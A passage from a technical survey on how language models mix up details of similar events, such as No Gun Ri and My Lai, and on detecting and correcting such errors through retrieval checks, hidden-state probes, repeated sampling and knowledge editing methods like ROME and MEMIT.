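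Their remedy was to have a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, and to put the summary at the start of every passage from that document. Across four kinds of legal document, this roughly halved the share of passages retrieved from the wrong document. A plain summary worked better than one that legal experts had designed to bring out the differences between contracts. In a historical collection, the summary might be "Killing of Vietnamese villagers by US soldiers at My Lai, 16 March 1968", which would at least identify the massacre that the anonymous passage describes.

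Retrieval is easier in other collections. *AfriEconQA* (2026) tested it on World Bank reports on African economies. For 91–96% of questions, at least one of the first five passages came from the right report, but the exact passage was among them for only 42–50%. These results are closer to the legal ones than they look, because the measures differ. If one passage in five comes from the right document, that is an 80% mismatch by the legal measure but a success by the World Bank measure. The model would still have four passages from other documents in its prompt, and would have to bind each detail to the right source.

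The evidence closest to historical research comes from *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026), which used French parliamentary debates and two newspapers from 1887, with 1,782 questions that a language model wrote and a historian checked. For questions about a single passage, the top result was the right passage 54.8% of the time and came from the right day 66.3% of the time. So in about one case in nine, the top result came from the right day but was the wrong passage. Filtering by date would easily separate No Gun Ri from My Lai, but it can't separate two debates held on the same day.

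Questions that needed two sources were much harder. The first three search results included everything necessary for only 15.5% of them. GPT-OSS-20B, the best of the four models that answered the questions, got 58.9% of the single-passage questions right and 18.9% of the two-source questions. Pellet and colleagues think the way they selected questions inflated these scores. But none of the four was a leading model even when the study appeared, and stronger models would probably do better with the same passages.

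A wrong passage can also mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. *CounterRefine* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer and then searches again for evidence for or against it. The second search corrected some answers but made others wrong, mostly by finding a nearby event, milestone or date plausible enough to replace the right one. *HiKEY* (2026) reports a similar problem with Wikipedia articles that share a name such as "Apollo". Once a system had chosen the wrong article, further passages from that article reinforced the mistake.

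A model might catch such errors by comparing the documents with what it learned in training. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), researchers altered retrieved texts, for instance by swapping names or shifting dates, then prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to state the text's answer, state its own answer, and resolve any conflict. The model was right 70–88% of the time, depending on the type of alteration. But this approach requires the model to have already learned the fact, so it should help least with obscure events, for which people most need documents.

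Someone who finds a blend in such a system can often locate the fault by reading the retrieved passages. If the prompt contained only articles on My Lai, retrieval failed. If it contained both the right year for No Gun Ri and 1968, the year of My Lai, the model probably misused the dates. If 1968 appeared nowhere in the prompt, it must have come from the model's weights. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, made a similar comparison for six systems that store facts about a user across conversations. Some failures occurred because the right memory was missing, and others because the system retrieved it but used it badly. Adding similar but irrelevant memories worsened performance.

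### Checking that the source is about the same event

A system that gives a source for each claim should make blends easier to catch, but it can name the wrong source. *EVis+* (2026) describes a program that explores scientific data and supports its findings with quotations from the geoscience literature. Of 1,240 quotations that its developers could trace to a real passage, 57 (4.6%) were credited to the wrong publication.

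The simplest automatic check looks for the claimed number anywhere in the source material. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested this check on papers written by AI research agents. It accepted 87–95% of the claims whose number came from the wrong source or from no source. It also accepted 88% of deliberately wrong numbers, because they matched something in the source material by chance. Wrong years often match in the same way when the source is a long list of events.

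A better check has to cover the event and the type of detail as well as the value. Suppose an answer gives 504 as the death toll of No Gun Ri. The simple check passes if any passage contains 504, and an article on My Lai does. The stricter check passes only if a passage gives 504 as the death toll of No Gun Ri, and none should.

The check has to work out which event each sentence describes, even when the document as a whole is about $T$. This is the same binding problem that the original model had to solve. For example, the Associated Press investigation of No Gun Ri also discusses My Lai, so a document-level check could accept a detail about My Lai because it appears in an article about No Gun Ri.

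Language models used as checkers have trouble with this. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separates three checks on a citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. An article comparing the two massacres would pass the first two checks for almost any claim about either. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that models judging whether a source was relevant disagreed most often about sources that were on topic but factually wrong.

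Pellet and colleagues found that a model acting as a checker was too lenient even when given the right historical documents. It approved all 20 answers that their historian had marked correct, but also 16 of the 30 marked incorrect, some of which may have been partly right. When given a reference answer instead of the documents, it approved only 6 of the 30 incorrect answers but rejected half of the correct ones.

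Some systems apply the restriction before the model writes anything. *Noēsis* (2026) matches names in the question to sources and instructs the model never to present data from one source as belonging to another. When its developers asked about a program that did not exist, the system declined to answer in all four runs and took no numbers from other programs. Four runs are too few to estimate an error rate. Asking about a fictitious massacre would be a sensible similar test for any system that answers questions about history.

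In the test of tool-using agents, strict checks on the identity and origin of each record stopped the agents from ever acting on the wrong record, but also led them to put off tasks that remained ambiguous. That delay would be useful for a question about "Bloody Sunday", since the system should ask whether the user means Dublin or Derry.

Even a perfect check shows only that a source supports a claim. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out this limit in its own method for tracing summaries to their sources. The Pentagon news story about No Gun Ri mistakenly gives the number killed as 248. An answer that repeated this figure would pass the check, because the story supports it and is about the right event.

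## Whether a model's internal state reveals a blend

Many people ask about history without giving the model any documents. If a model then dates No Gun Ri to 1968, the prompt contains no source to check the year against, but anyone with access to the weights can examine the hidden states behind the answer. Researchers have tried two ways of using these states. One is to train a classifier on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The other is to look for a signal that the model recognizes the name in the question, since models often invent details about names they don't recognize.

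Blends are hard for both methods to detect. A model may well recognize No Gun Ri, and it learned about 1968 from many texts.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. The simplest kind is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers ask a model many questions, mark the answers, and fit the formula to the marks. According to *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a somewhat larger classifier could distinguish true statements from false ones in this way.

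A probe will use any difference that predicts whether an answer was marked right or wrong. If most of the wrong answers in its training data are guesses about obscure people, it may learn to detect guessing, and would then miss errors that the model recalled confidently. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* adds that a high score from hidden states alone doesn't show that hidden states add information to signals that are easier to compute, such as the probability of the answer.

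### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a recognition signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

Most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero. Each direction $d_j$ is a *feature*, which is active when its $a_j$ is above zero.

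The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, for example, one feature responds to the film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

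These features also affect whether a model answers. When the researchers added a large amount of the unknown-entity feature to the hidden state, the smaller chat model declined nearly every question about unknown entities. Without intervention, it declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but it made one up when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. The unknown-entity feature also reduced the extraction heads' attention to the name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

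Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, which researchers traced in 2025. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. Haiku gave basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, but declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

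Haiku also made an error much like a blend. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The recognition features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. Haiku had apparently recognized Karpathy's name without being able to recall one of his papers. It declined when asked about a less well-known researcher.

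A half-familiar event could produce a confident error in the same way. If a model has seen the name No Gun Ri often enough to recognize it, that recognition switches off the default refusal, even if the model's memory of the date is weak. The model then answers with the year that has the most support, which could be 1968. No one seems to have tested this on historical events, and Ferrando and colleagues' main comparison can't settle it because they discarded the entities that fell between known and unknown. The account of Haiku is also incomplete, since activating the model's unknown-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan.

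*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both whether models recognized a name and whether they answered accurately about that person. It tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But under strict grading, the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. More lenient grading raised these numbers to 6 and 33.

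The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Detecting such errors was much harder than detecting invented names. The probe's best score among famous athletes was 0.93, for the largest model, but that comparison included only nine athletes with wrong answers. In the most evenly balanced comparison, the probe scored 0.58. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined only twice and hedged only once.

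### Errors that look like correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain why some errors are so hard to detect. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention from the last position to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

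$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the predictions before and after blocking, and $KL$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing.

If the predictions changed more than they did for the average right answer, the researchers called the error *associated*, because it depended on something the model had learned about the name. They called the remaining errors *unassociated*. In their example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago makes an associated error, because it relies on a real link between him and the city. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland, the error is unassociated.

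Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors were mostly about well-known people. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular, while unassociated errors made up 34% and 94%, respectively.

Inside the model, associated errors looked like right answers. In both cases, information from the name flowed strongly to the last position and pushed the hidden states for different people apart. By layer 25 of Llama, their average similarity had fallen to about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

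| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At one setting, a detector caught 60% of the associated errors but also flagged 32% of the right answers. If 10 out of 100 answers were associated errors and the other 90 were right, it would catch 6 of the errors and flag about 29 right answers.

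Training the model to decline also worked poorly for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had produced such errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was no higher than its refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly, which was 29.5%. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

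Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and are a much weaker sign of whether the answer is true. They acknowledge that the attention result follows partly from their method, because they used attention to the name to sort the errors. The hidden-state results are better evidence. Still, 0.69 is above chance, so the states contain some information about this kind of error. The study covers only two small models and four relations, all about people.

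### Which group blends belong to

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on the name, but did not check whether the wrong answer was true of someone else. Any claim about which of their groups blends belong to is therefore an inference.

Suppose a model's stored information about My Lai and No Gun Ri overlaps, so that the name No Gun Ri brings up 1968, the year of My Lai. The model would then enrich the name and extract the year just as it does in correct recall. Blocking the name would greatly change the model's predictions, so the error would probably count as associated, and a probe would have little basis for distinguishing it from correct recall.

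An error partway through an answer should be equally hard to detect. If a model mistakes the commander at No Gun Ri for Captain Medina and then correctly recalls a fact about Medina, its hidden states during that recall should look normal. Any sign of the error would have to appear in the earlier step, when the model misidentified the commander.

In overshadowing, by contrast, the name has too little influence, so blocking that influence would change little and the error would count as unassociated. It would still differ from the guess about Brenda Johnston, because unassociated errors usually spread probability over many answers, whereas an overshadowed question can have one very probable wrong answer. A probe that relies on the weak signal from the name might catch this kind of blend, while one that relies on uncertainty would not. Researchers could test this by running Cheang and colleagues'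 detectors on the models that Zhang and colleagues trained to overshadow invented dates, since the source of each wrong date is known.

A detector of missing knowledge would also miss many of the errors that Hu and colleagues found with their pairs of scientists. In 61% of the errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with less thinking, the model had learned both decisive facts. Errors where a model had learned neither fact made up at most 5.5% of the total in any setting.

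### Distance from a memorized state

Some studies report a much cleaner separation between right and wrong answers. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, taught a model made-up identifiers, each with its own code. In their account, each learned fact creates an *attractor*, a region that the hidden state moves toward as the model produces the answer. If $\mu_i$ is the center of the region for fact $i$, a simple version of their measure is the distance to the nearest one:

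$$d(h) = \min_i \lVert h - \mu_i \rVert$$

The model's hidden state ended up near a memorized state when the model had learned a code, and drifted when it had not. Distance from a memorized state separated these two cases far better than the uncertainty of the model's output did, and never caused a correct answer to be rejected. It also separated them when a model without the extra training answered ordinary factual questions.

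However, Liang and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer about a fact the model never learned. In a blend, the model has learned the wrong detail as a fact about another event. Suppose a model is asked the year of No Gun Ri, and its hidden state is at a distance of 2 from the stored state for My Lai's year and 9 from the stored state for No Gun Ri's year. The nearest distance is 2, so the answer is classified as correct recall. Measuring the distance to No Gun Ri's own state would reveal the error, but that requires knowing which stored state is the right one.

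The paper's other type of failure is more like a blend. When the prompt contradicts a stored fact, two attractors compete, and the model can give the wrong answer without becoming less confident. But this competition is between the prompt and the model's memory, and two stored events might not compete in the same way.

*Hallucination Basins* (2026) has a similar limitation. It contains a theorem that a hidden state caught in a region linked to hallucination stays there from layer to layer if attention is spread almost evenly over the prompt. That condition suits a model that gets no useful signal from the question, but in the associated errors the name provided a strong signal.

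History also seems to be harder for these geometric methods. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best detector scored 0.75 on the most serious factual errors about history, compared with 0.92 for mathematics. Less serious errors, which would probably include one wrong year in an otherwise accurate account, were harder to detect in every subject. The same methods scored up to 0.96 at detecting irrelevant answers, but a blend is usually relevant. The detector in *Phantom Merge* did equally well on faulty shopping claims, but in that case the agent's own prompt contained the evidence against a claim.

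### Asking the same question again

Users of commercial models can't see the hidden states, but they can ask a question several times and compare the answers. A common way to score the result is *semantic entropy*. A program groups $n$ answers by meaning, counts the number $n_c$ in each group, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \ln \frac{n_c}{n}$$

| Five answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
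| 1968 every time | 0 |
| 1968 four times, 1950 once | 0.50 |
| Five different invented names | 1.61 |

Semantic entropy works well for inventions that change from one answer to the next. In the largest Polish model Brzezinka tested, it averaged 0.26 for famous athletes, 0.97 for invented ones and 1.29 for obscure ones. He also reports an AUROC of up to 0.87 for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but that figure includes the obscure and invented athletes, so it can't be compared directly with the probe results for famous athletes alone.

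The entropy of a model's answers is 0 if it gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is correct or a blend. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was wrong about the lie-detector scene from *Seinfeld* in all 36 direct trials.

Repeated sampling is more likely to expose a blend when the competing details have similar probabilities. In the earlier example with invented associations, 1968 was 2.2 times as likely as 1950, so the model would choose it 69% of the time. Five sampled answers would all be 1968 only about 16% of the time ($0.69^5$), so a user would usually see some disagreement. If the model chose 1968 95% of the time, all five would agree in 77% of cases. Sampling therefore works worst when one event is much better known than the other, which is also when overshadowing should be most common.

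Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeated in all 15 samples. They tested several detection methods on these and on errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the AUROC scores were:

| Method | Errors that never varied | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.62 | 0.85 |
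| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the first group because the researchers chose those errors for their lack of variation. The probe still worked fairly well, and better than Cheang and colleagues' probes did on associated errors. This may be because trivia questions are so varied that a probe can learn which kinds are hard. The lower scores of probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another support this explanation, at only 0.69 to 0.79 on the unvarying errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found similar scores of 0.70 to 0.73 for financial questions that a model had answered the same way all eight times.

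Larger models made fewer errors that varied across repeated samples, but the number of errors that never varied stayed about the same or rose slightly. Liang and colleagues likewise found that the fraction of confident hallucinations grew with model size even as total errors fell. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of them.

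The last row of the table shows the benefit of adding a second model. Tan and colleagues had it process the first model's answer, trained another probe on its hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This helped because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. The Llama model is also five times as large and probably knew more of the answers. Two models may share blends more often than other errors, because both probably learned from web text that mentions My Lai far more than No Gun Ri.

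### Asking in different words

Rewording a question can reveal more than repeating it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in up to 30 wordings that added no hints. With ten wordings, the models could correct 62% of their errors under at least one of the conditions tested, which also varied the instructions and sampling settings. Claude Opus 4.8's mistake about *Seinfeld* would be among these correctable errors.

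But rewording a question won't necessarily show which answer is right. For a typical question in this group, the model was correct for only 13–17% of the wordings, so a majority vote would still choose the wrong answer. Disagreement among the answers is a reason to consult a source. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it hasn't necessarily stored a false fact, because retrieved text in the prompt may have caused the error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests for this by removing that text. If the model then strongly favors the right answer, the text was probably the cause.

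Another 36% of the errors persisted under every condition without any sign of doubt. Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, and among those based on uncertainty, the ones that used internal states were best at detecting persistent errors. This result can be reconciled with Cheang and colleagues' results because the two studies sort errors differently. An error can persist because the model never learned the fact. Hidden states reveal that kind of error well, but a persistent blend could still look like correct recall in them.

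The simplest change was an instruction that allowed the model to say it didn't know. With it, the share of errors that were persistent and always confident fell from 36% to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed doubt under at least one condition. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confident errors.

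## What happens when the stored facts are edited

Anyone with access to a model's weights can try to correct a blend through *knowledge editing*. This changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact, such as 1950 for the year of No Gun Ri, without repeating the training. Editing can also test whether a model stores two events in overlapping form. If it stores My Lai and No Gun Ri this way, an edit to one should also change its answers about the other.

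### Finding a layer and rewriting part of it

The best-known editing methods look for the layers that matter most in recalling facts and change the weights there, so researchers call them *locate-then-edit* methods. Most of them descend from ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. To find the layers, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used *causal tracing*, the test that Choe and colleagues later ran on several model families. It adds noise to the subject's embedding, restores one hidden state at a time and measures how far the right answer recovers. The *indirect effect* of a state is the probability that restoring it adds:

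$$IE = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Over 1,000 statements, noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention contributed 1.6. The researchers concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

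ROME then treats part of one such MLP layer as a linear associative memory, like the small one worked out by hand earlier. The key, $k_1$, represents the subject. ROME computes it by averaging the layer's internal activity over short random texts that end in the subject's name, so the relation plays no part in it. The value, $v_*$, is a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it. Gradient descent finds this vector, with a penalty for changing how the model continues a sentence such as "No Gun Ri is a". The weights then change as follows:

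$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_1)\,(C^{-1}k_1)^\top}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_1$ gives $\hat{W}k_1 = v_*$, so the layer outputs exactly the new value for this subject. The change is "rank-one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and stands in for everything else the layer has stored.

ROME makes one edit at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes thousands together and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer the change is

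$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of all the edited subjects, $R$ holds the gaps between their new values and what the layer outputs now, and $C_0$ is a weighted version of $C$. ROME treats the new fact as an exact requirement, while MEMIT accepts the closest overall fit, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out.

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on 10,000 real facts from the zsRE question set. Few other editing tests use new answers that are true, so this one is closer than most to correcting a model's mistakes. GPT-J got 26.4% of the answers right before the edits and 96.7% after them, or 89.7% when the researchers reworded the questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the model got only 21.0% of the new facts right and 0.9%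 of the unrelated ones.

The unrelated facts came from a random sample, though. Correcting what a model stores about No Gun Ri might damage one fact about My Lai and leave almost everything else alone, and a random sample would very rarely include that fact.

### How much of an edit reaches another event

ROME's formula predicts that damage. Let $\delta = v_* - Wk_1$ be the change that the edited event needs, and let $k_2$ be the key of some other event. The output for the other event changes by

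$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k_2 = \delta\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_1)^\top k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1}$$

Because $C$ is symmetric, the order of the two keys in the numerator doesn't matter, and the other event receives a share $p$ of the edit:

$$p = \frac{k_2^\top C^{-1} k_1}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

If the two keys are the same, $p$ is 1 and both events receive the whole edit.

Suppose a model dates both massacres to 1968, and someone edits No Gun Ri to 1950. In the simplest case the layer's output for each event was $v_{1968}$, so $\delta = v_{1950} - v_{1968}$. The output for My Lai becomes $(1-p)\,v_{1968} + p\,v_{1950}$:

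| Share $p$ | My Lai's output after the edit | Year the model gives for My Lai |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 of 1968, 0.95 of 1950 | 1950 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 of 1968, 0.05 of 1950 | 1968 |

With $p$ at 0.05, the repair works. With $p$ at 0.95, it gives No Gun Ri the right year but also gives that year to My Lai, so one blend replaces another. If the vectors for the two years are equally long and at right angles, the year for My Lai switches at $p$ = 0.5. In a real model, later layers also affect the answer, so the switch may not happen exactly there.

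Two events can resemble each other closely and still have a low $p$, because $C$ discounts whatever many keys have in common. Take the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number stands for "massacre by American soldiers" and the second for what differs. Without $C$, $p$ would be (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If the first direction is three times as strong as the second in the Wikipedia sample, $p$ is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If it is nine times as strong, $p$ is zero. Keys that differ only slightly can therefore be separable if what they share is common enough across the sample.

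Small shares add up over many edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, showed that after $n$ edits, the output for an unedited fact $j$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

If each of 1,000 edits also shifts an unrelated fact by 5% of the edit's size, in directions unrelated to one another, the shifts typically add up to about 1.6 times the size of a single edit ($0.05 \times \sqrt{1000}$). *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as GPT-J was repeatedly edited with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, another editing method, but recall of facts about neighboring subjects worsened steadily under both.

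### Mayakovsky and Bukovsky

Hu, Cao and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in eleven open models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs that clearly overlapped. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models, which is another reason to doubt that larger models blend more.

Their most striking pair is Vladimir Mayakovsky, the poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, the Soviet dissident. According to the paper's text, $p$ is above 0.95 for this pair in the first layer of four models. Its tables are a little less uniform:

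| Model | Share of a Mayakovsky edit reaching Bukovsky | Share of a Bukovsky edit reaching Mayakovsky |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two directions can differ because the denominator of $p$ contains only the edited subject's key. The researchers say that if someone edited Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer, the model would also give French for Bukovsky. They attribute such pairs to a close relationship between the facts.

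A simpler explanation is that the two names end in the same letters. The researchers took each key from the last token of the subject, and a long surname spans several tokens. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token's embedding. Any two subjects with the same last token therefore have identical keys there, even if the rest of their names differ. All the GPT-J pairs with a value of 1.00 fit this pattern: Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, Ulyanov and Nekrasov, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The next-highest value is 0.13. In GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP and can add information from earlier tokens, which would explain why most of these pairs score slightly lower there.

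By the same reasoning, "the My Lai massacre" and "the No Gun Ri massacre" would have the same key in GPT-J's first layer, because both end in "massacre". The model could still tell them apart, because several layers of attention could have added the place name before the layers where ROME and MEMIT make their edits.

The paper reports that overlap tends to be greater in later layers, but it names no pairs there, so Mayakovsky and Bukovsky may well be far apart by layer 6. Its measure of overlap is also hard to interpret. The researchers used *kurtosis*, which is high when most values are near the average and a few are very far from it, and they treated high kurtosis as a sign of weak overlap. But a handful of pairs at 1.00 also raises kurtosis, so the first layer could appear to have less overlap than later ones partly because it contains the most extreme overlaps. A better test for blending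 would compute $p$ for similar events at the layers that editors change, then check whether editing one event moves the other as far as the formula predicts.

### Correcting several details of one event

A blend often needs more than one correction. The constructed account of No Gun Ri has four details from My Lai, including the death toll and the court-martial. All four corrections have the same subject, and ROME and MEMIT build the key from the subject alone, so the four keys are almost the same.

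That is a problem for both methods. Suppose ROME first corrects the death toll, so that the layer outputs $v_1$ for the key $k$. When it then corrects the court-martial, it requires the layer to output $v_2$ for the same $k$. The death toll survives only if $v_2$ happens to preserve it. If MEMIT fits both values together, and nothing else pulls on the result, the closest fit is the average:

$$\hat{W}k = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

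Each correction then arrives at half strength.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found the damage this argument predicts. They assembled 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, and compared several edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. On GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, the single-subject edits went clearly worse with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET. In a sequence of edits, the first edit fared much worse if the last one concerned the same subject. In GPT-J, the keys for two edits to one subject had a similarity close to 1.

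Three other methods, which don't build keys this way, showed little difference between the two conditions, but they were also less effective overall. Duan and colleagues propose no remedy. An editor could in principle search for one value that produces all four corrected details, instead of a separate value for each.

### Editing a whole event

Another approach gives the editing method a description of the event and leaves the model to work out which facts follow. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this, ELKEN, in *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, using 1,515 invented events. In one, the footballer Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. After the edit, the model should change its answers about his club and league, treat the captain of Inter Miami as unknown, and still give the same date of birth for Messi.

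ROME and MEMIT weren't in the test because the researchers considered them unsuitable for anything but single facts. The methods they did try include fine-tuning, placing the event in the prompt, and SERAC, which uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns the event before adding it. The results for GPT-4 on factual questions were:

| Method | Affected facts answered correctly | Events with every affected fact correct | Unrelated answers unchanged |
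|---|---|---|---|
| Event always in the prompt | 73.5% | 39.0% | 56.9% |
| Event retrieved by similarity | 68.7% | 36.5% | 56.1% |
| SERAC | 31.4% | 9.7% | 80.6% |

Each method changed either too much or too little. With the event in the prompt, GPT-4 updated most of the affected facts but also changed 43% of its unrelated answers. SERAC changed fewer unrelated answers but missed most of the facts that should have changed. After fine-tuning on the event descriptions, the three open models got at most 4.7% of the affected facts right. The count of changed answers is probably too high because answers had to match exactly, so a reworded answer would count as a change.

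Working out which facts an event changes is hard for two reasons that also matter for historical events. First, some effects can be inferred only with the help of a second fact. GPT-4 answered 79.5% of the questions that needed no background knowledge and 62.0% of those that did, even though it could recall 95.7% of the background facts when asked for them. Second, some effects remove an answer without supplying a new one. More than a third of the affected facts in the test should have become unknown, and GPT-4 got 63.6% of these right, compared with 79.9% of the rest.

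Replacing Calley's name with another officer's would not correct the claim that a court-martial convicted him for No Gun Ri, because nobody stood trial for it.

### Does an edited model know the new fact?

After an edit, a model can repeat the new answer without treating it as a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, by adding the word "not" to prompts. In one example, an edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The researchers then ask the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model treats the edit as a fact, it should complete the sentence with something other than English.

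Each method made 2,000 edits on each of four test sets. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows how often the model gave the edited answer, as a range across the methods:

| Test set | Ordinary question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

In the reverse experiment, the researchers edited in negated statements from Multi-CounterFact, such as "Darrieux's language is *not* English." When asked the ordinary question, the model still gave the denied answer, in this case English, 76–86% of the time. The researchers also asked models to judge whether the new statements were true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct questions but judged only 37.3% of the same statements true.

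Liu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts, much as an attacker can fool an image classifier with a tiny change to the image. Part of this conclusion is consistent with how the key is computed. The key comes from the name alone, so the edit attaches "English" to "Darrieux" largely regardless of the surrounding words.

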